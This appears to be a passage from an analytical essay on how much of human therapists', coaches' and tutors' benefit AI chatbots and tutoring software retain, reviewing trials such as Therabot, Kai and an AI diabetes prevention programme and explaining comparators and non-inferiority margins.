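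Severely depressed people seem to depend more on human contact than on the helper's qualifications. Singla and colleagues found no significant difference between specialists and non-specialists at any level of severity, and in Pakistan the app with a lay helper had a larger advantage among the more depressed women than among the less depressed. But these were subgroup comparisons, which are easy to get wrong, and Choi's lay counsellors fell short with a fairly depressed group.

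Guides may help partly by getting people to finish the course. *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* cites a review in which 72 per cent of people completed internet CBT with a therapist's guidance, 65 per cent with help from administrative staff who offered no therapy, and 26 per cent with no support. However, *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services* describes an anxiety trial in which telephone or email guidance raised completion without improving anxiety.

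### Tutors and tutoring software

Replacing professionals with other people seems to reduce the benefit more in tutoring than in therapy. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites the review by Nickow and colleagues as finding an effect of 0.59 SD for certified teachers and 0.21 SD, or 36 per cent as much, for non-professional tutors, a group that includes volunteers. Nickow's 2020 review found that paraprofessionals, such as trained teaching assistants, also did better on average than non-professionals. However, teachers and volunteers mostly worked in different trials, with different pupils and programmes, so the gap between them is not purely due to the type of tutor.

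Tutoring software built before large language models was nearly as effective as human tutors in a 2011 review by the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn. The review compared human tutors and *intelligent tutoring systems*, which respond to each step of a student's working, with teaching that covered the same content without tutoring. Human tutors had an effect of 0.79 SD and the software 0.76 SD, a retention ratio of 96 per cent. In 2016, James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher found a similar median effect of 0.66 SD in 50 evaluations of such systems, but the effects were much smaller on standardized tests than on tests written for the study.

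Gains on standardized tests are likely to be smaller. Gurung and colleagues report an average effect of 0.08 SD on these tests for IXL, a widely used program that adapts practice questions to each pupil. That is about a quarter of the 0.3 SD in Nickow's 2024 review of human tutoring. Comparing IXL with VanLehn's systems is crude, because IXL mainly sets practice, while those systems coached pupils through problems.

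Pupils in studies of tutoring software also usually sit in a classroom or laboratory at a set time, with an adult who expects them to work, whereas someone using an app at home is alone. VanLehn's figure of 96 per cent therefore suggests that software can replace a tutor's explanations when somebody else sets the timetable and supervises.

Researchers can also estimate what people contribute by adding them back to the software. Gurung and colleagues followed 635 pupils at one American middle school who used the learning program IXL, alone in the autumn and with help from university students over Zoom in the spring. Among pupils near the middle of their year group, time on the program rose by 25 per cent, and progress on a standardized test rose from about 1.3 times the national norm to about twice the norm. The study had no control group, and the improvement over the whole sample was smaller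 and not statistically significant. Average scores rose far more than expected in the fifth and eighth grades but by roughly the expected amount in the sixth and seventh, a difference that would be surprising if the tutors were responsible for the improvement.

An earlier study by the same group compared matched pupils with and without human helpers. The helpers made no significant difference to state test scores overall, but pupils who started one SD below average gained an extra 0.15 SD. So weaker pupils, like more depressed patients, seem to lose the most when human support is removed.

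### Losses when a programme grows

Tutoring often loses much of its effect even when people still deliver it. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken (2024) pooled 265 randomized trials of human tutoring. When they narrowed the sample towards large American programmes that aimed to raise standardized test scores, the effects were only a third to a half as large as in the full sample. That is a bigger loss than most of the therapy replacements produced.

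The World Health Organization's therapy programme was also losing quality as Pakistan tried to expand it through overworked health workers, which is partly why Rahman and colleagues developed their app.

Whether software avoids this loss depends on what causes it. A company can offer software to more pupils without hiring weaker tutors, but if large programmes do worse because sessions get cancelled or pupils stop taking part, the software will do worse too. Gurung and colleagues describe a trial in which remote tutors combined with software raised scores by only 0.05 SD, and pupils' use of the software varied widely. Pupils who used it as much as recommended gained 0.26 SD, but they were probably keener to begin with.

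A seller who starts from small trials of human tutors may therefore need to reduce the expected effect twice, once for expanding the programme and once for replacing the tutors with AI. If the trials show 0.40 SD, expansion halves it, and the AI retains 75 per cent of the remainder, the expected effect is 0.15 SD.

### How much of the effect survived

| Replacement | Human contact that remained | Share of effect retained | Source of estimate |
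|---|---|---|---|
| Lay counsellors for clinicians | Full sessions | 62% on depression, about 100% on disability | One trial, Choi and colleagues |
| Guided internet course for usual therapy | Short weekly calls | About 93% on recovery | Two trials of one service, Knapstad and Smith |
| Unguided for guided internet course | None | 75% against waiting lists, 50% against usual care | Network meta-analysis, Karyotaki and colleagues |
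| Non-professional tutors for teachers | Full sessions | 36% | Separate trials, Nickow and colleagues |
| Tutoring software for human tutors | Usually a supervised setting | 96% | Separate trials, VanLehn |

Replacements for therapists remained fairly effective when they followed a manual or a course and a person stayed involved, even for a few minutes a week. In Karyotaki's analysis, the effect was a quarter to a half smaller without that person, and the loss was greater for people with worse depression. The tutoring results match this pattern less closely. Human contact was not enough for non-professional tutors to do well, perhaps because many of them had less structured material, while highly structured software did well under supervision.

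### Whether a chatbot is more like a guided or an unguided course

One argument for treating conversational AI as guided is that the human guides did little. In Norway the weekly calls were supposed to last 15 to 20 minutes and to cover progress and completed exercises. A language model can do this at any hour and at greater length. It can also reply when a client writes that an exercise made things worse, whereas a fixed online course carries on to the next lesson. Completion figures support the argument too, because nearly as many people finished with support from administrative staff as with support from therapists, so clinical skill can't be the main reason people finish.

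But those figures also support the opposite view. If the staff offered no therapy and people still finished, the most likely reason is that someone expected them to. Only about a quarter of users completed the unsupported courses, which also had the clinical material. A chatbot may not motivate clients to finish in the same way, because they can abandon it without letting anybody down.

Guides also work within a wider service. Therapists in the Norwegian trial assessed every client before treatment, excluded people with severe depression or a risk of suicide, and could ask a client to come in. Someone who downloads an app gets none of this unless the company provides it. Both guided and unguided internet courses also consist of fixed lessons. An AI that improvises its sessions may deliver something different, so even the results for unguided courses could overstate its benefits.

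The disagreement is about whether a response is enough or whether it has to come from a person. The internet therapy trials can't settle this, because the guides who responded were people. VanLehn's review gives some support to the view that a response is enough, since software that responded to each step of a student's work nearly matched human tutors. However, there were probably adults nearby, and their presence may have helped.

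Guided and unguided courses did about equally well for people with mild depression, so the choice between them may hardly matter for this group. For people with more severe depression, I think the unguided results are the better starting guess for an AI that works alone, and the guided results for one whose users hear regularly from a member of staff. The starting guess for the AI alone is therefore about 0.2 SD against usual care. A company that wants to claim 0.4 would need a trial showing that its software helps users as much as a human guide does.

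## Comparing AI with human providers: which control group was used

By 2026 researchers had tested several AI therapists, coaches and tutors directly, so companies no longer had to guess their effects from the results of lay counsellors and internet courses. The conclusions such a trial supports depend on its *comparator*, meaning what the participants who didn't use the AI received. A trial with a waiting list as its comparator estimates how much the AI helps, but it can't compare the AI with human providers because no participant saw one. A trial that compares the AI with a person estimates the provider difference, but it can't show whether either of them helped. Calculating a retention ratio requires a group with the AI, a group with a person and a group with neither.

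### Therabot and the 51 per cent

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on a large language model. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave Therabot to about half for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. The most widely quoted result comes from Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, which reported that depressed users' symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent.

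The change within the group that used Therabot includes whatever would have happened without the chatbot. People tend to volunteer for trials when they feel unusually bad, and many then recover somewhat on their own. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points among depressed Therabot users and by 2.6 points among depressed people on the waiting list. Therabot's effect is the difference, 3.5 points. The waiting-list group improved about four-tenths as much as the users did. By eight weeks the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the waiting-list group had improved about half as much.

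A difference of 3.5 points is still a good result for a month with an app. But no clinician treated anyone in the trial. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) introduced it as evidence that AI bots can deliver therapy "with as much efficacy as — or more than — human clinicians", a claim that comes from comparing Therabot's effect with the effects that therapists achieved in other trials.

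Heinz and colleagues estimated Therabot's effect on depression at 0.85 to 0.90 SD, above the usual estimate for psychotherapy of about 0.7. The raw changes suggest a smaller effect, nearer 0.6 (3.5 points divided by the SD of the changes, about 6 points). So Therabot appears somewhat better or somewhat worse than human therapy depending on how the effect is calculated.

The choice of control group matters even more. Therabot was compared only with a waiting list, whereas the psychotherapy estimate combines trials that used waiting lists with trials that used usual care. In Karyotaki's analysis of internet courses, effects were about 0.4 SD larger against waiting lists than against usual care. This difference is more than half the size of the psychotherapy estimate and is unrelated to who or what delivered the treatment. The trials of human therapists also had different patients and mostly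 ran for longer than four weeks.

### Two coaching trials side by side

Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022) compared separate trials more carefully in *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy*. In the first trial, human coaches worked with clients for ten months from October 2017. In the second, an AI chatbot coached different clients for ten months from November 2019. Both trials used the same questionnaires, and each had its own randomly chosen control group. Clients in both trials made more progress towards their goals than their control groups, and by the end the chatbot was as effective as the human coaches.

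The two control groups make this better evidence than a comparison of raw improvements. If everybody in the second trial had found their goals harder to reach, the control group would have struggled too, and the difference between the groups might not have changed. But as with the two psoriasis trials described earlier, the comparison assumes that similar people would have responded equally in either trial. That is doubtful here, because the second trial ran through the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. An always-available chatbot might have been unusually useful to people stuck at home, or clients might have had less chance to act on its advice.

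The trials also measured only goal attainment, which suits a chatbot that does little except help people set and review goals. Terblanche and his co-authors suggested that AI could replace coaches who follow a simple, mechanical model, but not more skilled coaches.

### Human coach, chatbot or waiting list

Two of the same researchers later ran a trial with all three groups. In *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) randomly assigned 114 managers, nearly all from one international education company, to a human coach, a chatbot or a waiting list. The coaches had 14.5 years' experience on average and offered four weekly one-hour sessions over Zoom in May 2024. The researchers asked the chatbot group to spend an hour a week texting the chatbot on WhatsApp.

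| Outcome after a month | Human coaching against waiting list | Chatbot against waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Success on first goal | 0.63 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Success on second goal | 0.75 SD | 0.22 SD |
| Reduction in stress | 0.52 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Resilience under pressure | 0.26 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Belief in one's own ability to cope | 0.58 SD | 0.66 SD |

On the two goals, the chatbot's retention ratio was about 30 per cent and neither of its effects was statistically significant, although the researchers had predicted that it was most likely to help with goals. Human coaching had significant effects on every outcome in the table except resilience. This shows that the trial had *assay sensitivity*, the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one, so insensitive questionnaires can't explain the chatbot's poor results.

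De Haan and colleagues think the chatbot's apparent success in the last row may be due to chance. Self-belief in the chatbot group had risen by only 0.05 SD since the start of the trial, and the group's advantage over the waiting list disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

A significant effect for coaches and a non-significant one for the chatbot don't by themselves show that coaches are better. The main tables compare each form of coaching with the waiting list, not the two forms with each other. Judging from the published averages, the human group finished ahead of the chatbot group by about 0.4 SD on the first goal and 0.5 SD on the second. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the confidence interval for the first goal runs from just below zero to about 0.85 SD. The evidence favours the coaches, but a retention ratio of 30 per cent is a very rough estimate.

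It's also unclear how much of the gap is due to the coach being human. The human coaches used video calls, while chatbot users typed messages. Chatbot users averaged about 86 minutes in total (4.8 sessions of 18 minutes), while each human coach offered four hours. Twelve of the 37 people in the chatbot group barely used it or never started, compared with one of 38 in the human group. Excluding these people raises the chatbot's effect on the first goal to 0.42 SD but hardly changes its effect on the second. The people who persisted may also have been more motivated to begin with.

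The chatbot was partly scripted. It followed a fixed sequence of coaching steps and used a language model to word its questions and summaries to fit the conversation. A product from late 2026 that talks freely, aloud and at length differs from it in nearly every respect, so a company selling one could reasonably object to this trial being used to judge its software. By the same reasoning, the company can't use the favourable 2022 result, which came from an even older chatbot.

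The researchers did not preregister their hypotheses and analysis plan, and participants rated their own success. People in the chatbot group knew that colleagues had human coaches, which might have disappointed them, and four asked for a human coach instead. The result may differ from the 2022 result for several reasons, including that the new trial was much shorter and studied senior managers rather than students.

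### Kai and group therapy

The largest three-group trial of an AI therapist tested Kai, a commercial chatbot that works inside messaging apps. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to twelve weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reported that the students responded better to Kai than to group therapy.

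On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai users finished 2.17 points better than students in group therapy and 2.15 points better than those on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore did 0.02 points worse than the waiting list. Kai outperformed a course of therapy that had no measurable effect on anxiety, as any effective treatment would have. Calculating a retention ratio for anxiety would mean dividing by approximately zero.

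Without the waiting-list group, the trial would have shown only that an AI outperformed psychologists by 2.17 points. Most readers would have assumed that the psychologists had helped, with no way to check.

The trial compared Kai with group therapy rather than one-to-one therapy. A clinical psychologist led groups of about 20 students for 90 minutes a week, so an equal share of the session would have given each student about four and a half minutes to talk. Students attended 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average, so poor attendance doesn't explain Kai's better result. Kai users spent a similar amount of time, about 83 minutes a week according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), but all of it concerned their own problems. Contact time is therefore less of a confound than in the coaching trial. However, this trial still can't separate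 the effect of replacing a person with software from the effect of replacing a large group with individual attention.

Anat Shoshani led the trial and is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, she declines to describe the result as AI being "better than therapy". She suggests that a weekly group may not have been enough during a prolonged period of stress in Israel, when some students needed more individual and continuous support.

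### The other outcomes, and a second paper

A few months later, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, described a trial of Kai with 977 students. This is almost certainly the same trial with 18 fewer people, so counting the papers as two trials would count the same students twice. Both papers describe the same three groups and an average age of 23.1 years. Average use of Kai was 1,645 words a week in one and 1,643 in the other. The registry entry for the later paper's trial lists 995 participants and links to the earlier paper. Yet the later paper gives 977 as the number of people randomized and does not cite the earlier one.

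The later paper is useful because it gives the effect of group therapy on each outcome.

| Outcome after twelve weeks | Kai against waiting list | Group therapy against waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 2.08 points better | No difference |
| Depression | 1.91 points better | 1.25 points better |
| Well-being | 8.92 points better | 3.28 points better |
| Life satisfaction | 2.50 points better | 1.49 points better |
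| Post-traumatic stress | No difference | No difference |

The well-being results are the best evidence that Kai can do better than a human-led treatment, because group therapy did improve well-being and Kai improved it more. The difference was 5.63 points on a 100-point scale (interval 2.57 to 8.69). For depression, the retention ratio was 153 per cent, but the difference between Kai and group therapy was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

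Ratios above 100 per cent also reflect how little the group therapy achieved. Its effect on depression was about 0.24 SD, a third of the usual estimate for psychotherapy. If individual therapy had produced an effect of 0.7 SD in these students, or about 3.6 points, Kai would have retained 53 per cent of it. The 0.7 SD is a guess based on other trials, but the example shows that the same chatbot can have a retention ratio of 153 per cent or 53 per cent depending on which human treatment it replaces.

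Much of Kai's benefit was preventing symptoms from getting worse. Anxiety fell by 0.9 points among Kai users and rose by about 1.2 points in both other groups. The effect might be smaller in a calmer period, when students on a waiting list would probably stay the same or improve.

The differences in anxiety and well-being remained three months after treatment ended, although about 35 per cent of the students in each group had dropped out by then. The students reported all the outcomes themselves and knew which treatment they were getting. Clinicians also reviewed conversations that the software flagged as risky, so the trial tested Kai with human oversight.

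### The missing comparison with individual therapy

The Kai team also registered a trial that would bear more directly on claims about replacing therapists. Its entry in a public trial registry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (ISRCTN, 2025), describes a second experiment that compares Kai with weekly individual counselling at the university and with a waiting list. The registry marks the whole study as completed. But when the team last edited the entry in April 2026, it listed results only for the group-therapy trial, and the enrolment figure of 995 matches that trial alone. No results from the second experiment appear to have been published. The team may have cancelled it or may still be analysing the data.

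Even if the results are published, they may reveal little about how Kai compares with individual counselling. The protocol, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), planned for 984 people in the group-therapy trial but only 164 in the individual-counselling trial, or about 55 in each group. Even if Kai and the counsellors had identical results, the confidence interval would extend nearly 0.4 SD in either direction, so Kai could still lose more than half of therapy's usual benefit. The protocol predicts "equal or superior results" but doesn't state how much worse Kai could do and still count as equal.

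The later paper calls the trial preregistered but says data collection began on 10 April 2025, and the team didn't register the trial until 12 May. The main paper names only the five outcomes in the table above as primary, but the registry also lists substance use.

### An AI tutor against a class

The best-known trial of an AI tutor built on a language model compared it with an active-learning class. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) studied 194 students on an introductory physics course at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home with the AI tutor and another in class, where students worked through problems in groups with help from teaching staff. The median student learned more than twice as much with the AI, in less time. The researchers estimated the effect at between 0.73 and 1.3 SD.

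The class was an *active control*, meaning a real alternative activity, and it was a good class by university standards. Beating it is therefore more impressive than beating a waiting list. The result is directly relevant to a university that wants to replace some of its classes with AI tutoring, at least for short lessons with strong students who are tested immediately afterwards.

But no student in the trial had a human tutor. One-to-one teaching lets students go at their own pace and ask about whatever confuses them, which even a good class can only partly allow. A human tutor would offer the same advantages, so the AI's lead over the class might come from the one-to-one format rather than from anything specific to software. The trial's results would be the same whether a human tutor would have beaten the class by 0.5 SD, which would make the AI better than the tutor, or by 1.5 SD, which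 would make it worse.

The 0.9 SD that tutoring contributed in Bloom's studies doesn't fill the gap, because it comes from schoolchildren and from a comparison with a different sort of class. Using it anyway would make the AI look roughly as good as a human tutor.

### Pooled results for therapy chatbots

Two meta-analyses from November 2026 put the average effect of chatbots on depression below the psychotherapy estimate of 0.7 SD. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants and found an effect of 0.40 SD on depression and almost none on anxiety (0.03 SD). *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI chatbots, which found average effects of 0.21 SD on depression and 0.14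 SD on anxiety. The effect on anxiety was not statistically significant, and neither was the effect on depression when the confidence interval was calculated with a more cautious method.

Dividing these effects by 0.7 gives 57 per cent and 30 per cent. Neither figure is a retention ratio, because the chatbots and the therapists were compared with different control groups. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, five trials compared the chatbot with a self-help book, three with a waiting list and two with conventional care. The books may have done some good. If they reduced depression by 0.2 SD and a chatbot reduced it by 0.4 SD more, the chatbot's effect compared with nothing would be 0.6 SD. Using the same kind of control group for both chatbots and therapists could therefore raise the chatbots' percentages considerably.

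Other differences are harder to correct for. Many of the chatbot users were students or other adults with mild symptoms, who have less room to improve than patients in a clinic. Some trials lasted only a week or two. Eight of the ten chatbots in Yuan's analysis selected their replies from prepared material, so the higher of the two averages mostly reflects an older kind of software. The lower average comes from 20 trials of generative AI, but according to Yesil, 14 of them had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk.

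Even people on waiting lists change by different amounts from trial to trial. Depressed people waiting for Therabot improved by 2.6 points in four weeks, while students waiting for Kai got about one point worse in twelve. If Therabot's users had improved by the same 6.1 points but been compared with Kai's waiting list in Israel, Therabot would have appeared about twice as effective. Nobody matched the chatbot trials to the human trials on this, so pooling averages out some of the variation only if the two sets of trials happen to have similar mixes of waiting lists.

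*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, an October 2026 review of trials with students, describes their comparators as waiting lists, information, simple digital tools and other chatbots. A meta-analysis of such trials can estimate precisely how much chatbots help compared with these alternatives. Adding more trials of the same kind would not show how chatbots compare with human providers, because these trials have no human-provider group.

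### When the alternative is no care

Many developers would reply that human therapy is the wrong comparison because most people who could use a chatbot can't afford a therapist, live too far from one, have been waiting for months or would never ask for help. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory developed Therabot, told Dartmouth that he wants generative AI to reach "the huge number of people outside the in-person care system". Shoshani makes the same case for people who are waiting for therapy or never enter it.

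The argument is correct for these people. They need to know how much better or worse they would do with the AI than without it, and a trial with an untreated group estimates that difference. A chatbot that retained only 30 per cent of a therapist's effect would still be worth having if it was safe and cheap and the alternative was nothing. Withholding it until it matched a therapist would deprive people of a benefit for the sake of a treatment they were never going to get.

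However, a waiting list is not quite the same as no care. People who have been promised a treatment may put off doing anything else about their problem, which makes the treatment look better by comparison. People with no therapist also still have books, free internet courses and general-purpose chatbots. For someone who could take a free course, a trial comparing the paid chatbot with that course would be more useful. By this standard, the books used in other chatbot trials were a better comparator than the Therabot trial's waiting list.

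The argument also depends on the product reaching only people who would otherwise go without. Suppose that a chatbot improves symptoms by 0.3 SD compared with nothing, and a therapist by 0.7 SD. If 20 of every 100 users would have seen a therapist but use the chatbot instead, the average gain drops from 0.3 to 0.16 SD. If more than 43 would have done so, users are worse off on average than if the chatbot had never existed. This is a realistic concern, since the Kai protocol included a prediction that users would become less inclined to seek traditional therapy. But many people who intend to see a therapist never do, so some of these users might not have had therapy anyway.

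A buyer can also change what users would have received without the AI. A university that offers a chatbot to students on its counselling waiting list is adding to the support they get. If it later cuts the number of counsellors because the waiting list has shrunk, some students will get the chatbot instead of a person, and for them the relevant comparison is with human counselling. Even a well-run trial against a waiting list can't support that decision.

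Companies often tell customers that their product is as good as a therapist, and tell critics that its users would otherwise have nobody. If the second claim is true, a company doesn't need evidence about human therapists to advertise its product. It can quote the product's own effect compared with an untreated group, such as Therabot's 3.5 points.

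## Non-inferiority trials

When a company claims that its software is as good as a therapist, a trial that found no significant difference between the two is weak evidence on its own, because small trials often miss real differences. Suppose that human tutoring raises scores by 0.30 SD and an AI tutor has no effect. A trial that gives 50 pupils a human tutor and 50 the AI would find no significant difference about two times in three.

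The confidence interval is more informative. In a trial of this size, the 95% interval extends about 0.39 SD on either side of the estimated difference, so even if both groups had the same average outcome, the AI could be worse by more than the entire benefit of human tutoring.

In a *non-inferiority trial*, researchers decide in advance how much worse than a person the AI can perform and still be acceptable. This limit is the *non-inferiority margin*, and the AI passes only if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a larger shortfall. An AI that passes is unlikely to be worse than a person by more than the margin, but it may still be worse.

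### Setting the margin

The method comes from drug research. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers trials that compare a new drug with an established one, usually because a placebo trial isn't an option.

For a tutoring product, researchers would start with past trials of human tutors against no tutoring. If these gave an average effect of 0.30 SD, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.40, the researchers would use the lower end, 0.20, because the true effect may be that small. Drug statisticians call this figure M1. It is the largest defensible margin, because an AI that fell short of human tutors by more than their whole effect would be worse than no tutoring.

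The researchers then choose how much of the 0.20 the AI has to preserve. If they choose half, the AI may lose up to 0.10 SD, and that is the margin. After the trial, they calculate the confidence interval for the AI's result minus the human's, and the AI passes if the whole interval is above −0.10. If the AI finishes 0.02 SD behind with an interval from −0.08 to 0.04, it passes. With a quarter as many pupils, the interval would run from −0.14 to 0.10, and the AI would fail despite having the same average. In a larger trial, an AI with an interval from −0.09 to −0.01 would also pass, although the interval shows that it is worse than the human.

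A small margin requires a very large trial. Researchers commonly allow a 2.5 per cent chance of passing an AI whose true loss equals the margin (a one-sided alpha of 0.025), and want a 90 per cent chance of passing one that is truly as good as a person. The number of people in each group is then

2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ margin²

with the margin in SDs. For a margin of 0.10 this comes to about 2,100 per group. Detecting an effect of 0.30 SD against a waiting list takes only about 234 per group, because the difference is three times as large and the required number falls with its square. The 2,100 also assumes that the AI loses nothing. If it is really 0.02 SD worse than a human tutor, the trial needs about 3,300 per group for the same chance of success.

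Statisticians disagree about whether the new treatment should have to preserve a set share of the effect. EFSPI (2025), a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, argued in comments on the FDA guidance that ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough. It reasoned that a drug that does so would have beaten a placebo, and that the purpose of the trial is to show that the drug works. In the tutoring example, using M1 as the margin would raise it to 0.20 SD and cut the trial to about 525 pupils per group.

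That is reasonable for a drug that researchers can't ethically test against a placebo. A company that only wants to show that its AI tutor works can usually compare it with ordinary schooling, in a trial that is cheaper and needs no human tutors. The main reason to run a non-inferiority trial of an AI is to support replacing people with it, and a school considering this needs to know how much of the benefit it might lose.

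Sometimes researchers have no effect from which to derive a margin. If they had only the trial of Third Space Learning's human tutors to go on, they would have to set M1 at zero, and they could not show that an AI preserved any share of the human tutors' effect.

### When the human providers do badly

A trial with only an AI group and a human group has to assume, without being able to check, that the human providers helped as much as they did in past trials. Rho, a contract research firm, explains this assumption, called assay sensitivity, as meaning that the established treatment would have beaten a placebo by at least M1 if the trial had included a placebo group.

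If the tutors are new to the job, sessions get cancelled and many pupils don't turn up, the human tutoring may have no effect. An AI that does nothing is then as good as the tutors, and with 2,100 pupils per group it has a 90 per cent chance of passing the non-inferiority test. Poor delivery of the human treatment therefore makes it easier for a product to succeed, whereas in an ordinary trial against a waiting list, poor delivery of the product makes it harder. Kai, for example, would have had an easy test on anxiety, because the group therapy in its trial had no measurable effect.

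Non-use causes a similar problem. If the AI is 0.20 SD worse among pupils who use their tutor, but only half the pupils in each group use theirs, the intention-to-treat difference is about 0.10 SD. Researchers therefore often also analyze only the people who used the treatment as intended, although those people may no longer be comparable between the groups.

The human effect can also be smaller than expected even when nobody has been careless, as in large American tutoring programmes. If researchers set a margin of 0.10 SD based on small trials, but tutors in a big school district raise scores by only 0.10 SD, an AI tutor could provide none of that benefit without exceeding the margin.

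An untreated third group lets researchers check whether the human tutoring worked in the trial. This group can be small. If the human and AI groups have 2,100 pupils each, about 124 untreated pupils would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting a human tutoring effect of 0.30 SD.

A three-group trial can also do without the historical estimate, by testing whether the AI has at least half the effect that human tutors have in the same trial. If the tutors' effect is 0.30 SD and the AI is as good as they are, the trial needs about 1,870 pupils, half of them with the AI and a quarter in each of the other groups. The two-group trial needs about 4,200. The three-group trial needs fewer pupils because it uses the tutors' actual effect instead of the cautious figure of 0.20 SD. If their actual effect is only 0.20 SD, it also needs about 4,200.

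The drawback is that some participants have to go without help. This matters little where people are already waiting for a place, but researchers couldn't justify making severely depressed patients wait a long time.

### Testing each product against the last

Once an AI has passed a non-inferiority trial, its maker may want to compare the next product with that AI instead of with people, because software is much cheaper. Small losses can then accumulate. If each product is 0.05 SD worse than the one before, the sixth has lost all of the original 0.30 SD. A product with a true loss of 0.05 SD has about a 37 per cent chance of passing a trial with a 0.10 SD margin and 2,100 people per group, and a company that fails can try again.

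The margin should shrink each time a new AI is compared with the previous one, because less of the effect is certain. In the example, the human effect is at least 0.20 SD and the first AI loses no more than 0.10 SD of it, so the first AI's effect is only certain to be at least 0.10 SD. If a second AI must preserve half of that, the margin is 0.05 SD and the trial needs about 8,400 people per group. Comparing each new product with human providers, or with an untreated group, would be simpler.

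Software often improves between versions, so a decline isn't inevitable. But a series of trials that each compare a product with its predecessor wouldn't reliably distinguish improvement from slow decline.

### The diabetes prevention trial

The Diabetes Prevention Program is a course in diet, exercise and weight loss for people with prediabetes, meaning blood sugar that is high but below the diabetic range. In the original trial, published in 2002, intensive lifestyle coaching cut new cases of diabetes by 58 per cent over three years compared with a placebo, according to the Timmerman Report. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now recognises local programmes based on it.

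*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an app could replace human coaches. The researchers enrolled 368 adults in Baltimore, Maryland, and Reading, Pennsylvania, who had prediabetes and were overweight or obese. They randomly referred 183 to Sweetch, an app with a digital scale, and 185 to year-long programmes led by human coaches.

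Participants succeeded if, after 12 months, they had done at least one of the following:

- lost 5 per cent of their weight
- lost 4 per cent and exercised for at least 150 minutes a week
- lowered their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over several months, by 0.2 percentage points

They also had to keep their HbA1c below 6.5 per cent, the threshold for diabetes, throughout the year.

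| Outcome | AI group | Human group |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target at 12 months | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |

The AI group's success rate was 0.2 percentage points lower, and the one-sided 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 8.2 points. The researchers had set the margin at 15 points, so the AI passed. It would also have passed under the stricter one-sided 97.5% interval used in the tutoring example, which would have put the limit at about 9.7 points.

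The individual parts of the target gave similar results. Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, report that 16.9 per cent of the AI group and 20.0 per cent of the human group lost 5 per cent of their weight, a gap that could easily be chance. (Their abstract gives 12.6 and 12.4 per cent for the combined target, but those figures belong to one of its parts.)

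The trial was also more independent than most trials of commercial AI products. It was funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) discloses that Sweetch's maker and the human programmes were paid for their services, but says the human programmes took no part in analysing the data.

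### Whether 15 points was a reasonable margin

*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), the trial's protocol, uses the 15-point margin to calculate the sample size but doesn't derive that margin from the human programme's effect. Doing so would have been difficult because the original trial's main result was a reduction in new cases of diabetes, which doesn't translate into points on this target.

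The margin still looks generous. The human group's success rate was 31.9 per cent, so the AI group's true rate could have been as low as about 17 per cent without exceeding the margin. How much of the human programme's effect this would preserve depends on how many people would have reached the target with no programme, which the trial didn't measure because it had no untreated group.

| Would have succeeded without a programme | Human programme's effect | Effect kept if the AI lost 15 points | Effect kept if the AI lost 8.2 points |
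|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9 points | 53% | 74% |
| 10% | 21.9 points | 32% | 63% |
| 20% | 11.9 points | None | 31% |
| 25% | 6.9 points | None | None |

So a loss of 15 points would have left half of the human effect only if almost nobody could reach the target unaided. Now that the results are in, the last column is more relevant because it uses 8.2 points, the largest loss compatible with the trial's interval. If 10 per cent of people would have reached the target unaided, the app kept at least 63 per cent of the human effect, taking the human success rate as exact. If 25 per cent would have reached it unaided, the trial can't rule out that the app had no effect.

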